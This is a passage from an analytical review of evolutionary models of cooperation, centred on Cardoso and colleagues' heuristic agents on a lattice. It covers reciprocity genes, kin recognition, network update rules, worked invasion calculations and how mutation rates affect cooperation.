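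The two imaginary neighbours also have entirely good or entirely bad records, while many records in an evolving population are mixed. Take an agent with a constant of 20, an indirect gene of 100, a punishment gene of −40 and all other genes at zero. It scores 120 against a pure cooperator and −20 against a pure defector, so it counts as a conditional cooperator. But against a neighbour that exploits it and cooperates with the other three, it scores 80 and cooperates 98% of the time. The agent from the worked decision would cooperate with that neighbour 10% of the time. A defector that targets a single neighbour could exploit the first agent for a whole generation but get almost nothing from the second.

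A label also doesn't describe how an agent treats strangers. The share of 0.90 is therefore good evidence that most agents distinguish habitual cooperators from habitual defectors, but not that they all enforce cooperation equally well.

### Which genes do the work?

Cardoso and colleagues inferred the importance of reciprocity and punishment from the gene values and the types. They did not remove genes one at a time to see whether cooperation survives.

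Gene values are weak evidence about causes, and not only because the direct and punishment genes overlap. In a neighbourhood where everyone cooperates, C and I are both 1, E is 0.6 and D is 0, so the score is always

constant + direct + indirect + 0.6 × payoff.

Adding 50 to the indirect gene then has the same effect as adding 50 to the direct gene or to the constant. A positive indirect gene may have spread because it made agents cooperate more reliably with cooperative neighbours, whether or not they gained anything from watching how those neighbours treated others. The published distributions show each gene separately, so we can't tell from them which gene values occur together in the same agent.

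Four removals would separate the contributions:

| Genes held at zero | What agents could no longer do | What a fall in cooperation would show |
|---|---|---|
| Direct and punishment together | Respond directly to how a neighbour treated them | Cooperation depends on direct reciprocity |
| Indirect | Respond to how a neighbour treated others | Watching other games adds something |
| Payoff | Respond to how much a neighbour earned | Holding back from high earners helps |
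| Punishment alone | Treat a defector much worse than a stranger | Agents need to be open to strangers and strict with defectors |

The first removal has to take out both genes, because either one alone can produce a conditional cooperator. Removing only the punishment gene is also informative, because the score would then be the constant plus a fifth of the payoff gene against a pure defector, and the constant alone against a stranger. An agent strict enough to resist defectors would also defect against most strangers, and two such agents would seldom start cooperating.

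A programmer should ignore the removed gene in decisions but leave its bits in the chromosome, so that mutation hits the other genes as often as before. Each removal is also worth running twice, once from a random start and once in a population that has already evolved, because a gene that cooperation needs in order to spread may be unnecessary later.

Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2024) separated the kinds of reciprocity in this way for a well-mixed population in *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity*. They restricted everyone to one source of information, which was how the partner had treated them, how the partner had treated others, or how other players in general had treated them. When a pair could expect to meet only twice, cooperation evolved only among agents who used the partner's treatment of others. When a pair could expect a hundred meetings, direct reciprocity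 produced the most cooperation. In both cases, agents who responded to how people in general had treated them ended up defecting. Neighbours in the heuristic model also meet a hundred times, so cooperation there would probably survive without the indirect gene, although nobody has tested this on the lattice.

### Why agents cooperate with strangers

Cardoso and colleagues calculated from the constant response that, at a mutation probability of 0.05 and a memory of one round, most evolved agents would cooperate with an unknown partner in a single game. Agents without memory have only this constant response as a gene, yet they evolve to defect. Without mutation, populations of these memoryless agents soon reach full defection.

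A neighbour without memory behaves the same whatever a player does to it, so each cooperative move only lowers the player's payoff, by 0.4 against a cooperator or 0.2 against a defector (before the division by four). Against a neighbour that reciprocates, cooperating in the first round can start a long run of mutual cooperation, which is worth more in longer matches. In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat spreads only if more than one player in 17 uses it when matches last ten rounds, but about one in 200 is enough when they last 100.

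Every pair of neighbours plays 100 rounds, so no agent in the model plays a game that is literally "one-shot". The constant shows how agents open a long relationship, and selection could not have favoured treating a single encounter differently.

*Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity in one-shot encounters* (Delton, Krasnow and colleagues, 2011) did include single encounters. In its simulations, 500 agents per generation met in pairs, and some pairs played one round while others played many. Each agent saw an imperfect clue to which kind of game it was in, then either played tit-for-tat or defected throughout. In one setting, half the pairs met only once, cooperating gave the partner three times what the cooperator gave up, and agents who believed they were in a single encounter were wrong 16% of the time. These agents still evolved to cooperate 87%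 of the time when repeated games lasted five rounds on average, and 96% when they lasted ten. An agent that mistakes a long relationship for a single game loses many rounds of cooperation, whereas the opposite mistake wastes its cooperation in only one round.

That result depends on how much agents lose after a bad start. The review *Why humans might help strangers* attributes the large loss to tit-for-tat being unforgiving. Agents in these simulations who defected at the start also had no way to make amends, whereas heuristic agents do. Between two agents like the one in the worked decision, an opening defection leads to about ten rounds of alternation. Each agent earns 1 point over two rounds of alternation and 1.2 over two rounds of mutual cooperation, so each loses about 1 of the 60 points it would earn from steady cooperation. Selection against defecting throughout is strong, but selection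 on the first move alone may be weak. In the model of Iliopoulos and colleagues, a separate gene controlled the first move, and selection hardly affected that gene, whose value drifted around 0.5.

The constant may also be positive because it enters every later decision. Agents in a cooperative population respond to cooperation far more often than to defection, so selection should act most strongly against failures to return cooperation. Leaving aside the indirect and payoff genes, suppose selection requires a score above 100 after cooperation but only a score below −30 after defection. The constant must then lie between −26 and 97, and its average over all qualifying gene combinations is about 36, which gives a stranger an 86% chance of cooperation. With equally strict thresholds of 60 and −60, the average would be close to zero. Cooperation with strangers could thus be a by-product of reliably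 returning cooperation. Giving the first move its own gene would show whether this is so, because that gene should also become positive if selection favours a cooperative opening.

Later work casts doubt on the wider idea that repeated play leads to generosity towards strangers. In *Super-additive cooperation*, Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024) modelled pairs who could transfer any amount to each other instead of choosing between two moves. With a narrow set of strategies, reciprocal cooperation evolved and persisted. It broke down when mutation could also produce strategies that give more than a stingy partner and less than a generous one. These strategies invaded cooperative populations, then gave way to others that reduced their transfers step by step. Raising the number of interactions from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. The heuristic model offers only two moves, so it can't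 test this weakness directly. Its agents can still cut back by cooperating slightly less often, but at a mutation probability of 0.05 such agents do not take over.

When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated play with competition between groups, agents often evolved to reciprocate generously inside their group and grudgingly outside it. The heuristic model has no groups, but a similar division appears once agents can tell who resembles them.

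### A gene for similarity

When Cardoso and colleagues added the gene that weights similarity between chromosomes, the level of cooperation barely changed. The one exception on the lattice was a modest rise among agents without memory at low mutation rates.

With a memory of one round and a mutation probability of 0.05, the similarity gene became the main source of cooperation. The constant and direct genes turned neutral or negative, and the payoff gene reversed its sign. The indirect gene stayed mostly positive and the punishment gene negative. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated the calculation for a single game with an unknown, unrelated partner, most agents defected.

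Part of this change only shifts weight from one gene to another. Neighbours on a lattice usually descend from a recent common ancestor, so their similarity is close to 1 and the similarity gene adds nearly its full value to every decision, including the first. Between neighbours, a constant of −40 and a similarity gene of 120 therefore act like a constant of about 80, and these agents would be inclined to cooperate from their first meeting.

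The calculation for strangers also understates how often agents would cooperate in any likely encounter, because it uses the constant alone, which amounts to setting similarity to zero. Two chromosomes of random bits share about a third of their 1s by chance, and selection would make evolved ones more alike. With the same two genes, an agent would cooperate with a stranger 12% of the time at a similarity of zero and 50% of the time at one third. Agents still clearly come to favour their relatives.

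Agents that can detect similarity still need memory. With the extra gene, a chromosome for one round of memory has 48 bits. If about half are 1s, a newborn with one mutation has a similarity of about 0.96 to its parent. Even at its maximum of 127, the similarity gene would lower the score for this newborn by only about 5 points, although the flipped bit may have turned a conditional cooperator into an exploiter. Other agents can detect this change only from the newborn's behaviour, which would explain why the punishment gene stays negative and why similarity helps agents without memory so little.

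Models with tags, which are visible inherited markers that need not reveal anything about behaviour, run into the same difficulty. According to *Transitions between homophilic and heterophilic modes of cooperation* (2015), Riolo and colleagues showed in 2001 that tags can sustain cooperation in single games without spatial structure. But they assumed that agents with similar tags always cooperate, and Roberts and Sherratt found in 2002 that without this assumption cooperation evolved only if the population had spatial structure. Tags do better on a lattice. *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) reports that a cluster of agents that cooperate only with their own tag will always grow when surrounded by defectors with another tag, whatever the cost of cooperation, because its members help one another and give the defectors nothing. Defectors with the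 cluster's own tag can still exploit it.

Cardoso and colleagues conclude that reciprocity can dominate only where agents cannot recognise kin perfectly. In their simulations, though, recognition and reciprocity worked together, and an agent's closest relatives included the mutants it most needed protection from.

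## Why do reciprocal rules spread, and does the lattice matter?

A heuristic spreads when each agent that carries it leaves, on average, more than one copy in the next generation. Cardoso and colleagues ran simulations and did not calculate this number, but for simple strategies it follows from the payoffs and the copying rule. The arithmetic below, which is not theirs, separates the effect of repetition from that of the lattice.

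### Four invasions by hand

Suppose that agents never make mistakes and that nothing mutates. Over the 100 rounds of a generation, two neighbours earn the following from each other:

| Pair | First agent earns | Second agent earns |
|---|---|---|
| Any two that cooperate throughout | 15 | 15 |
| Two defectors | 5 | 5 |
| Defector and unconditional cooperator | 25 | 0 |
| Defector and tit-for-tat player | 5.2 | 4.95 |

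In the last row, the defector gets 0.25 in the first round and the tit-for-tat player gets nothing. Both get 0.05 in each of the other 99 rounds.

At the end of each generation, an agent competes for five sites, its own and its four neighbours'. Its chance of winning a site is its share of the total earnings of that site's five candidates, and its expected number of copies is the sum of its five chances.

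A single defector among unconditional cooperators earns 4 × 25 = 100. Its neighbours get nothing from it and earn 45, and agents further away earn 60. The defector keeps its own site with a probability of 100/280, or 0.357. At each neighbouring site it competes with the exploited neighbour and three agents on 60, so its chance is 100/325, or 0.308. On average it leaves 0.357 + 4 × 0.308 = 1.59 copies, so defection spreads.

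If the population plays tit-for-tat instead, the defector earns 20.8, its neighbours earn 49.95 and everyone else earns 60. Defection takes the defector's own site with probability 20.8/220.6 and each neighbouring site with probability 20.8/250.75, so the defector leaves 0.43 copies on average. With repeated play, a defector therefore usually disappears within a few generations instead of spreading.

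In the reverse case, a single tit-for-tat player among defectors earns 19.8, its neighbours earn 20.2 and the rest earn 20. It loses so little by cooperating once with each neighbour that it is almost as fit as a defector, but it leaves an average of 0.99 copies, so it does not tend to spread.

Two adjacent tit-for-tat players surrounded by defectors spread on average. Each earns 15 from the other and 4.95 from each of its three defecting neighbors, for a total of 29.85. Each has a 0.248 chance of placing a copy at its own site, the same chance at its partner's site, and a 0.271 chance at each of the three other sites next to it, so it leaves an average of 1.31 copies.

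Adjacent pairs of tit-for-tat players form easily on the lattice because an agent's offspring land next to it. A lone tit-for-tat player leaves no copies about 33% of the time. About 12% of the time it keeps its own site and wins a neighbouring one, so the next generation starts with an adjacent pair.

Real heuristics are less exact than tit-for-tat. The agent from the worked decision cooperates with a steady defector about three times in 100 rounds. Alone among defectors, it would leave 0.96 copies on average, while a lone defector among agents of its kind would leave slightly under half a copy. Mistakes at this rate don't change the pattern.

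### How much the lattice adds

The same arithmetic applies to a well-mixed version in which each agent plays 100 rounds with four randomly chosen partners and the next generation copies from the whole population. A lone defector would leave an average of 1.67 copies among unconditional cooperators and 0.35 among tit-for-tat players, and a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors would again leave 0.99. All three values are close to those on the lattice.

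The pair is different. Two tit-for-tat players in a large well-mixed population almost never meet, so each still expects 0.99 copies instead of 1.31. The share of the population that reciprocators need there before they can grow is 1/(2n − 3) with these payoffs, where n is the number of rounds:

| Rounds per generation | Copies of a lone defector among tit-for-tat players, on the lattice | Copies of each of two adjacent tit-for-tat players, on the lattice | Share tit-for-tat needs in a well-mixed population |
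|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.59 | 0.55 | Cannot grow |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.90 | Cannot grow |
| 3 | 0.87 | 1.03 | 1 in 3 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1.14 | 1 in 7 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1.23 | 1 in 17 |
| 100 | 0.43 | 1.31 | 1 in 197 |

With three rounds, the lattice matters a great deal, because a pair of reciprocators is enough to start reciprocity there, while a well-mixed population would need a third of its members to reciprocate already. With 100 rounds, it matters much less. In a population of 1,024, seven tit-for-tat players would be enough without any spatial structure, and the descendants of a single one would reach that number by chance about one time in eight. A first generation with random genes would also contain about 13% conditional cooperators, roughly 25 times the required share.

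The choice of 100 rounds therefore favours reciprocity with or without a grid. Cardoso and colleagues had a separate reason for long generations. They cite *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009), a review of populations that depart from the usual well-mixed assumptions. It reports that selection can suppress cooperation when it acts after too few games, even where cooperating is the rational choice.

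### Random networks and a missing control

In the simulations that Cardoso and colleagues ran on random regular networks, genes and types were much the same as on the grid. But without mutation, runs ended at many different levels of cooperation, depending on where they started, and low levels were more common on the random networks.

In games of 100 rounds, the invasion numbers above are the same on a grid and a random network to two decimals. In shorter games, an adjacent pair of reciprocators does slightly better on a random network, where the defectors beside the pair are seldom next to each other. With a single round, each member expects 0.59 copies there instead of 0.55. The network's shape matters more for larger clusters. On a grid, four reciprocators can form a square block in which each has two reciprocators as neighbors. Short loops are rare in a random network, so a small cluster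 there is usually a tree, whose members average fewer than two such neighbors and play more of their games against defectors. This may be why cooperation fails more often on random networks, though nobody has tested it.

In the extended model with a gene for similarity, the difference was in the other direction. Without memory or mutation, cooperation always disappeared on the grid but sometimes survived on the random networks.

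Agents on a random regular network still play the same four neighbours they copy from, and relatives still end up side by side, so the population is not well mixed. Cardoso and colleagues ran no well-mixed version, so their simulations cannot show how much cooperation would remain without a fixed neighbourhood. A suitable control would draw new partners at random for every generation, let each pair play its 100 rounds as before, and fill each site from five agents drawn from the whole population. Other researchers have made such comparisons with simpler strategies.

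### When neighbours are also rivals

Over two rounds, a defector earns 5 + 1 = 6 points, in Axelrod's units, from a tit-for-tat partner, and two tit-for-tat players also earn 6 each. Despite these equal scores, a lone defector's expected number of copies in the two-round row of the table above is 1.07. The defector gains because it lowers its neighbours' earnings and then competes with those same neighbours for sites. In a large well-mixed population, lowering a partner's earnings gives no such advantage.

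Nakamaru, Matsuda and Iwasa (1997), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in a Lattice-Structured Population*, found this effect in a model with only tit-for-tat players and defectors, using Axelrod's payoffs. After each round a pair played again with probability w, so the average relationship lasted 1/(1 − w) rounds. Agents with higher scores lived longer, and when an agent died, a copy of a random neighbour replaced it.

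In a well-mixed population, tit-for-tat players can hold out against rare defectors when w, the probability of another round, is above 0.5 (more than two rounds on average), but they can never invade when they are rare. On a ring of 500 sites with two neighbours each, tit-for-tat took over when w was above 0.6 and died out when it was lower, whatever the starting mixture. The ring thus let rare reciprocators invade, but when w was between 0.5 and 0.6 it also let defectors displace reciprocators that would have been safe in a well-mixed population.

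The square grid, with eight neighbours per agent, gave intermediate results. An approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours predicts that tit-for-tat wins from any starting share when w is above 0.77, or about 4.3 rounds, and loses from any starting share when w is below 0.49. Between those values, the outcome depends on how common tit-for-tat is at the start. Simulations broadly matched these predictions. On a 100 by 100 grid with w = 0.6, tit-for-tat won all 50 runs when it started at 70% or 90% and lost when it started at 50% or less.

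Nakamaru and colleagues explain the mixed result by two opposing effects. Clustering brings reciprocators together, which matters most when they are rare. But agents also benefit from harming neighbours, because a neighbour's death frees a site for their own offspring, and this works against cooperation when reciprocators are common. Relationships of 100 rounds correspond to w = 0.99, far above all of these thresholds.

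### One-shot games depend on the update rule

How strongly neighbours compete depends on who replaces whom, so the update rule can determine whether a network helps cooperation at all. The best-known result concerns agents that either always cooperate or always defect. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006) studied the donation game on networks where each agent has k neighbours. They asked when a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of N agents than a neutral mutant, which does so with probability 1/N.

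They first assumed death-birth updating: a random agent dies, and its neighbours compete for the empty site in proportion to their fitness. Selection then favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

Suppose a cooperator and a defector compete for the same empty site. Because offspring settle next to their parents, the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector has, which gives it an extra benefit b. It also loses c by helping each of its k neighbours, so it has the higher payoff if b exceeds ck. This condition is easier to meet when k is small, because the cooperator helps fewer neighbours and still has its extra cooperative neighbour.

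Ohtsuki and colleagues tested the rule with a million simulated runs per setting, in populations of 100 and 500 with 2 to 10 neighbours, and found good agreement on cycles, grids and random networks. The agreement was weaker where agents had different numbers of neighbours. In finite populations, the benefit-to-cost ratio had to be somewhat above k.

Two small changes to the update rule alter the result:

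| Update rule | What happens | Condition for cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | A random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the site | b/c > k |
| Imitation | A random agent keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour, in proportion to fitness | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | An agent reproduces in proportion to fitness and replaces a random neighbour | Never |

Under birth-death updating, the cooperator and defector that compete are neighbours. Apart from each other, the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, but the defector also gets help from the cooperator it competes with, so the two receive equal help. Helping lowers only the cooperator's payoff, so the cooperator always loses.

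The heuristic model is closest to imitation updating because a site's occupant competes with its neighbours, although the model updates all sites at once. With four neighbours, the condition for cooperation under imitation updating would be a benefit more than six times the cost. In Hauert and Szabó's simulations, which used the same grid but the Fermi rule, cooperators needed a benefit about 48 times the cost to survive. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the sixfold condition assumes weak selection, in which the game has only a slight effect on fitness. They do show that changing the copying rule can greatly change the benefit cooperators need on the same grid.

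The heuristic model's payoffs do not form a donation game, but a more general condition covers them. According to *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, selection favours strategy A over strategy B, when selection is weak, if

σ × (A against A) + (A against B) > (B against A) + σ × (B against B),

where the brackets stand for payoffs and σ is a number that depends on the population structure and the update rule. For a large well-mixed population σ is 1. For imitation updating with four neighbours it must be 1.4, since only that value reproduces the threshold of b/c = 6.

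With Axelrod's payoffs, unconditional cooperators in a single round need 3σ + 0 > 5 + σ, so σ must exceed 2.5. The grid's σ is only 1.4, which agrees with the finding that agents without memory evolve to defect. Tit-for-tat players over 100 rounds need 300σ + 99 > 104 + 100σ, so σ must exceed only 0.025. Even in a well-mixed population, σ is 40 times that threshold. The theory is only a rough guide here, because payoffs alone determine reproduction in the heuristic model and selection is strong. Its result does agree with the invasion arithmetic.

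### Repetition makes the update rule matter less

Ohtsuki and Nowak (2007), in *Direct reciprocity on graphs*, combined the two mechanisms. Their cooperators start by cooperating and stop when the partner defects, their defectors always defect, and the game is again the donation game with a probability w of another round. They calculated how large b/c must be for reciprocators to resist a few defectors, and how large it must be for a single reciprocator to have a better than neutral chance of taking over. These are the thresholds for networks with three neighbours per agent:

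| Average rounds | Resist, well-mixed | Resist, death-birth | Resist, birth-death | Take over, well-mixed | Take over, death-birth | Take over, birth-death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10 | 2.54 | 14.5 | 28 | 2.67 | 21.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.55 | 2.5 | 4 | 1.72 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.33 | 1.12 | 1.25 |

Under death-birth and imitation updating, the network lowers both thresholds. Under birth-death updating and pairwise comparison (the family of rules that includes the Fermi rule), the network makes it harder for reciprocators to resist defectors but easier for them to take over, much as in the model of Nakamaru and colleagues.

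All these differences shrink as relationships get longer. When pairs hardly ever meet twice, the required benefit-to-cost ratio ranges from 2.54 under the best update rule to 14.5 under the worst. At ten rounds, the thresholds for resisting defectors all lie between 1.08 and 1.17. At 100 rounds on average, the two thresholds for a well-mixed population would be about 1.01 and 1.03, so a network could lower them by at most 0.03.

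In a well-mixed population, a very rare reciprocator is always at a disadvantage, even with repetition and however large the benefit. On a network, reciprocators can have an advantage over defectors at every frequency. With ten rounds, three neighbours and death-birth updating, this requires a benefit of only 1.15 times the cost. The pair of tit-for-tat players with an expected 1.31 copies each is an example of this advantage.

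Ohtsuki and Nowak also allowed for the possibility that people with many partners may lose track of who did what. They let the error rate rise with the number of neighbours, up to one half, which is pure guessing. If the error rate reaches one quarter at ten neighbours, reciprocators under death-birth updating need a benefit-to-cost ratio of 1.29 with three neighbours, 2.79 with ten and 23.5 with a hundred, even in an endlessly repeated game. A sparse network can therefore support reciprocity by keeping the number of partners small. The heuristic model leaves out this advantage, since its agents have four neighbours and remember them perfectly.

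### Letting the update rule evolve

If results depend on the update rule, modellers need a reason to prefer one. Moyano and Sánchez (2008), in *Evolving learning rules and emergence of cooperation in spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, suggested letting the rules evolve by selection. They placed 10,000 unconditional cooperators and defectors on a square grid with four neighbours each, using Nowak and May's payoffs, and compared copy-the-best, payoff-proportional copying and proportional imitation. Under proportional imitation, an agent picks a random neighbour and copies it only if that neighbour earned more, with a probability that grows with the difference in payoff.

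In a well-mixed population, everyone ended up defecting, even when agents used different rules. On the grid, copy-the-best supported cooperation, but when everyone used proportional imitation, cooperators died out at every level of temptation. Some proportional imitators kept cooperating when they shared the grid with agents that copied the best.

*Coevolution of strategies and update rules in the Prisoner's Dilemma game* (Cardillo, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2010) extended this to networks of 5,000 agents with six neighbours on average. Agents copied a neighbour's update rule along with its strategy. Proportional imitation completely displaced payoff-proportional copying on every network, at every temptation and from every starting mixture. Copy-the-best displaced payoff-proportional copying only where cooperation won. On random networks, the population could split into cooperators using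 copy-the-best and defectors using payoff-proportional copying.

The heuristic model's own rule is nearly payoff-proportional copying, except that the site's occupant also competes. Payoff-proportional copying is weak in these contests because it sometimes copies agents that did worse. It can still describe reproduction, where less successful parents also have offspring, but it is a poor candidate for how people would learn. Cardoso and colleagues tried no other rule. Ohtsuki and Nowak's thresholds suggest that reciprocity over 100 rounds would survive a change of rule, but they cover two fixed strategies under weak selection, and no one has checked this for evolving heuristics.

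Based on results like these, Roca and colleagues warn that the details of who interacts and who copies whom can qualitatively change the outcome of evolutionary games, unlike in the models physicists are used to, where details hardly matter. They recommend modelling specific problems accurately over looking for universal results.

### After the first invasion

The discussion so far has covered whether reciprocators can become established and resist defectors. Mutation also introduces strategies between reciprocity and defection, and the case that the lattice matters is stronger when these are present.

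*Evolution of Cooperation in Spatially Structured Populations* (Brauchli, Killingback and Doebeli, 1999) compared a lattice with a randomly mixed population, allowing all probabilistic strategies that respond to the previous round. The lattice produced more cooperation and much less erratic evolution. Its most successful strategies were win-stay lose-shift and more generous versions of it. These recover quickly from mistakes, and defectors can exploit them less on a lattice because successful strategies form clusters. The heuristic model cannot express win-stay lose-shift, so it may leave out part of the lattice's effect on cooperation. *Direct Reciprocity in Spatial Populations Enhances R-Reciprocity As Well As ST-Reciprocity* (Miyaji, Tanimoto and colleagues, 2013) likewise found that one round of memory combined with spatial structure raised cooperation for every payoff setting tested,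 including very strong dilemmas.

Cardoso and colleagues took their local copying process from Lindgren and Nordahl's *Evolutionary dynamics of spatial games* (1994). In a related study, *Evolutionary Dynamics in Game-Theoretic Models*, Lindgren looked at repeated games with a fixed number of rounds. The only equilibrium in such games is for everybody to always defect. Players do better by defecting in the last round, since no one can retaliate, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round. Lindgren found that evolution usually avoided this state once agents had positions in space.

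The heuristic model's games also last a fixed number of rounds, but its agents have no gene that counts rounds, so no heuristic can defect only in round 100. If mutation could produce such a heuristic, it would earn an extra 0.1 from each cooperative neighbour, and later mutants could defect even earlier. Whether the lattice would stop this unravelling in this model is an open question.

Van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, studied the widest range of strategies. Mutants could play any strategy that can be carried out by a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of internal states that determine its next move. With repetition alone, well-mixed populations kept swinging between cooperation and defection, and defection was considerably more common. With a small amount of assortment, meaning that like meets like slightly more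 often than by chance, cooperation became high and players used conditional strategies to achieve it.

The cycles come from mutants that do as well as the residents. In a population of tit-for-tat players that make no mistakes, unconditional cooperators earn the same as everyone else, so their numbers can drift upwards. With the heuristic model's payoffs, a rare defector in a well-mixed population has an advantage once unconditional cooperators make up about 49% of it. On the grid, two unconditional cooperators among the defector's four neighbours are enough, giving it an expected 1.08 copies.

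The grid thus lets a breakdown start from a small patch but also confines it. Once the defector's offspring have taken over the patch, they meet conditional cooperators. At a straight front between tit-for-tat players and defectors, the tit-for-tat players earn 49.95 and the defectors earn 20.2. Each defector's site at the front switches to tit-for-tat with probability 0.38, and each tit-for-tat player's site switches to defection with probability 0.09, so the reciprocators regain the lost sites. In a well-mixed population, defectors that take over leave no region of reciprocators from which cooperation can spread back, so it can return only after mutation and chance produce enough reciprocators.

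Unconditional cooperators would also advance at first along a straight front, with probabilities of 0.24 and 0.17, but agents without memory still ended in full defection. Chance copying soon roughens the front, and a defector surrounded by cooperators earns 100 while a cooperator surrounded by defectors earns nothing. Isolated tit-for-tat players lose almost nothing, so a rough front harms them much less.

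## How does the mutation rate change the level of cooperation?

In the heuristic model, a little mutation makes cooperation more reliable than none at all, and a great deal of mutation destroys it. For four of the mutation probabilities that Cardoso and colleagues tried, a run of 500,000 generations works out as follows:

| Mutation probability | Mutants per generation | Flips along one line of descent in a full run | Outcome with one round of memory |
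|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | Anything from full cooperation to very little, depending on the start |
| 0.0001 | About one every ten generations | 50 | Large fluctuations |
| 0.05 | 51 | 25,000 | Highly cooperative in every run |
| 1 | 1,024 | 500,000 | Almost no cooperation |

Each mutation changes only one of the 40 bits, so along a line of descent a given bit flips about once in 40 generations when the mutation probability is 1, once in 800 at 0.05 and once in 400,000 at 0.0001. Even when every individual mutates, selection therefore has time to act on a gene before mutation changes it again, so the population ends up defecting instead of behaving at random.

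### Why the extremes do badly

Without mutation, copying can only reduce the variety of the 1,024 random heuristics in the first generation. Chance and selection have probably eliminated all but one of them long before the run ends. The final level of cooperation is then how often that heuristic cooperates with copies of itself, which may be nearly 100% for a strict reciprocator that sometimes forgives and about half for an inconsistent one. This would explain why the runs ended at so many different levels.

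At a mutation rate of 0.0001, the population can leave a bad state but has few chances to, because a line of descent collects only 50 mutations in the whole run and most of them hardly affect behaviour. At 0.05, the starting state no longer matters, and all runs reach a similar, highly cooperative level. Cooperation declines at higher rates.

The conditional cooperator from the worked decision gives an idea of why. Of its 40 possible flips, 34 leave its type unchanged. Three halve its cooperation with a steady cooperator, two make it cooperate with a steady defector about 38% of the time, and one turns it into an unconditional cooperator. When every newborn mutates, 15% of this agent's offspring belong to a different type. If we ignore the rare mutations that restore the type, the agent must leave 1.18 offspring on average to maintain its numbers. At a mutation probability of 0.05, it needs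 only 1.008.

If all five of a defector's genes are at −128, no single flip makes it cooperate noticeably after the first round, so its offspring inherit its behaviour intact however often they mutate. Bit flips have no preferred direction, but they do more damage to a rule that must treat two kinds of neighbour differently than to one that defects against everybody.

The 15% loss alone can't account for the collapse, since steady cooperation yields three times the payoff of steady defection. The altered offspring also harm the agents around them. If each of an agent's four neighbours has a 15% chance of having changed type, there is a 48% chance that at least one has. Reciprocators then spend much of their lives next to agents that don't reliably return their cooperation.

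Agents without memory show the reverse pattern. They soon reach full defection when there is no mutation, and raising the mutation probability adds some cooperation. The added cooperation comes from drift, the random change that mutation causes regardless of payoffs. A memoryless agent has only the eight bits of its constant response. At a mutation probability of 1, one newborn in eight has its top bit flipped, which turns a negative constant into zero or a positive number, so the agent cooperates at least half the time. That alone would make roughly a tenth of all moves cooperative. An unconditional cooperator surrounded by defectors earns nothing and leaves no copies, so mutation has to produce new ones in every generation.

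### How a little mutation helps reciprocity

Cardoso and colleagues observe that a small amount of noise can foster cooperation, but they don't trace the cause. Tkadlec, Hilbe and Nowak give the most detailed explanation in *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), which studies a well-mixed population.

Their players use reactive strategies, which cooperate with probability p after the partner cooperated and with probability q after the partner defected. Each player plays an infinitely repeated donation game with everyone else and may then revise its strategy. With probability u, it adopts random new values of p and q. Otherwise it picks a random member of the population and uses the Fermi rule, with K = 0.1, to decide whether to copy that member's strategy.

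Most earlier work on direct reciprocity assumed that the mutation rate u is close to zero. The population then consists of a single strategy almost all the time, and a simple formula gives each mutant's chance of taking over, which makes simulations much faster. Under this assumption, reactive players hardly cooperate unless the benefit is more than twice the cost.

Tkadlec and colleagues found that the assumption leaves out a great deal of cooperation. If mutation is the only force (u = 1), players cooperate exactly half the time, because for every strategy there is an equally likely one with cooperation and defection swapped. As u falls, selection begins to favour defectors and cooperation drops towards zero, in a region they call the valley. Near u = 0.1 cooperation suddenly rises to almost 100%, and it falls again as u approaches 0.0001. This second region is the hump. With 100 players,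 cooperation was highest at mutation rates between 0.01 and 0.03 for reactive strategies, and between 0.03 and 0.05 for strategies that also consider the player's own last move.

A version with only three strategies shows what mutation does. It has unconditional defectors, unconditional cooperators and generous tit-for-tat players who forgive one defection in ten. If the benefit is 1 and the cost 0.7, the average payoffs per round are:

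| Player | Against a defector | Against generous tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | −0.07 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Unconditional cooperator | −0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

When nearly everyone defects, a few generous tit-for-tat players do slightly worse than defectors because they forgive defection. They start to do better only when they make up about 26% of the population. If mutation is rare, the descendants of a single mutant have to reach that share by chance. Frequent mutation keeps adding reciprocators, so they depend less on chance to reach it, and defectors become much easier to displace.

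Once nearly everyone plays generous tit-for-tat, the share of unconditional cooperators can drift upward, and with these payoffs a rare defector can take over when that share exceeds about 22%. A few permanent defectors prevent this drift, because generous tit-for-tat loses only 0.07 to each of them while unconditional cooperation loses 0.7. If one player in a hundred is a permanent defector, generous tit-for-tat is ahead of unconditional cooperation by 0.0063. Under this copying rule, that small advantage cuts the chance that a single unconditional cooperator takes over a population of 100 from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 8,000.

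In this three-strategy system, the population consisted mostly of generous tit-for-tat players at mutation rates between about 0.025 and 0.06, and players cooperated roughly 90% of the time. At rates below about 0.004, almost everyone defected almost all the time. To test the role of unconditional cooperators, Tkadlec and colleagues replaced them with a second copy of the defectors. Cooperation then became high at all sufficiently low mutation rates, even though the change should have made it harder for reciprocators to succeed. This happened because populations of reciprocators could no longer drift into seemingly harmless unconditional cooperation.

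Both effects can operate in the heuristic model. Reciprocators need far less help to invade there, because games last 100 rounds and two adjacent reciprocators on the grid are enough to spread, so the first effect is mostly that mutation produces a reciprocator at all. The second effect fits the strongly negative punishment gene. At a mutation probability of 0.05, a population of agents like the one in the worked decision would produce about four newborns per generation that cooperate with cooperators only half the time. Agents that had lost the protection of their punishment gene would then earn less than their neighbours, so selection would act against any drift that weakened the gene.

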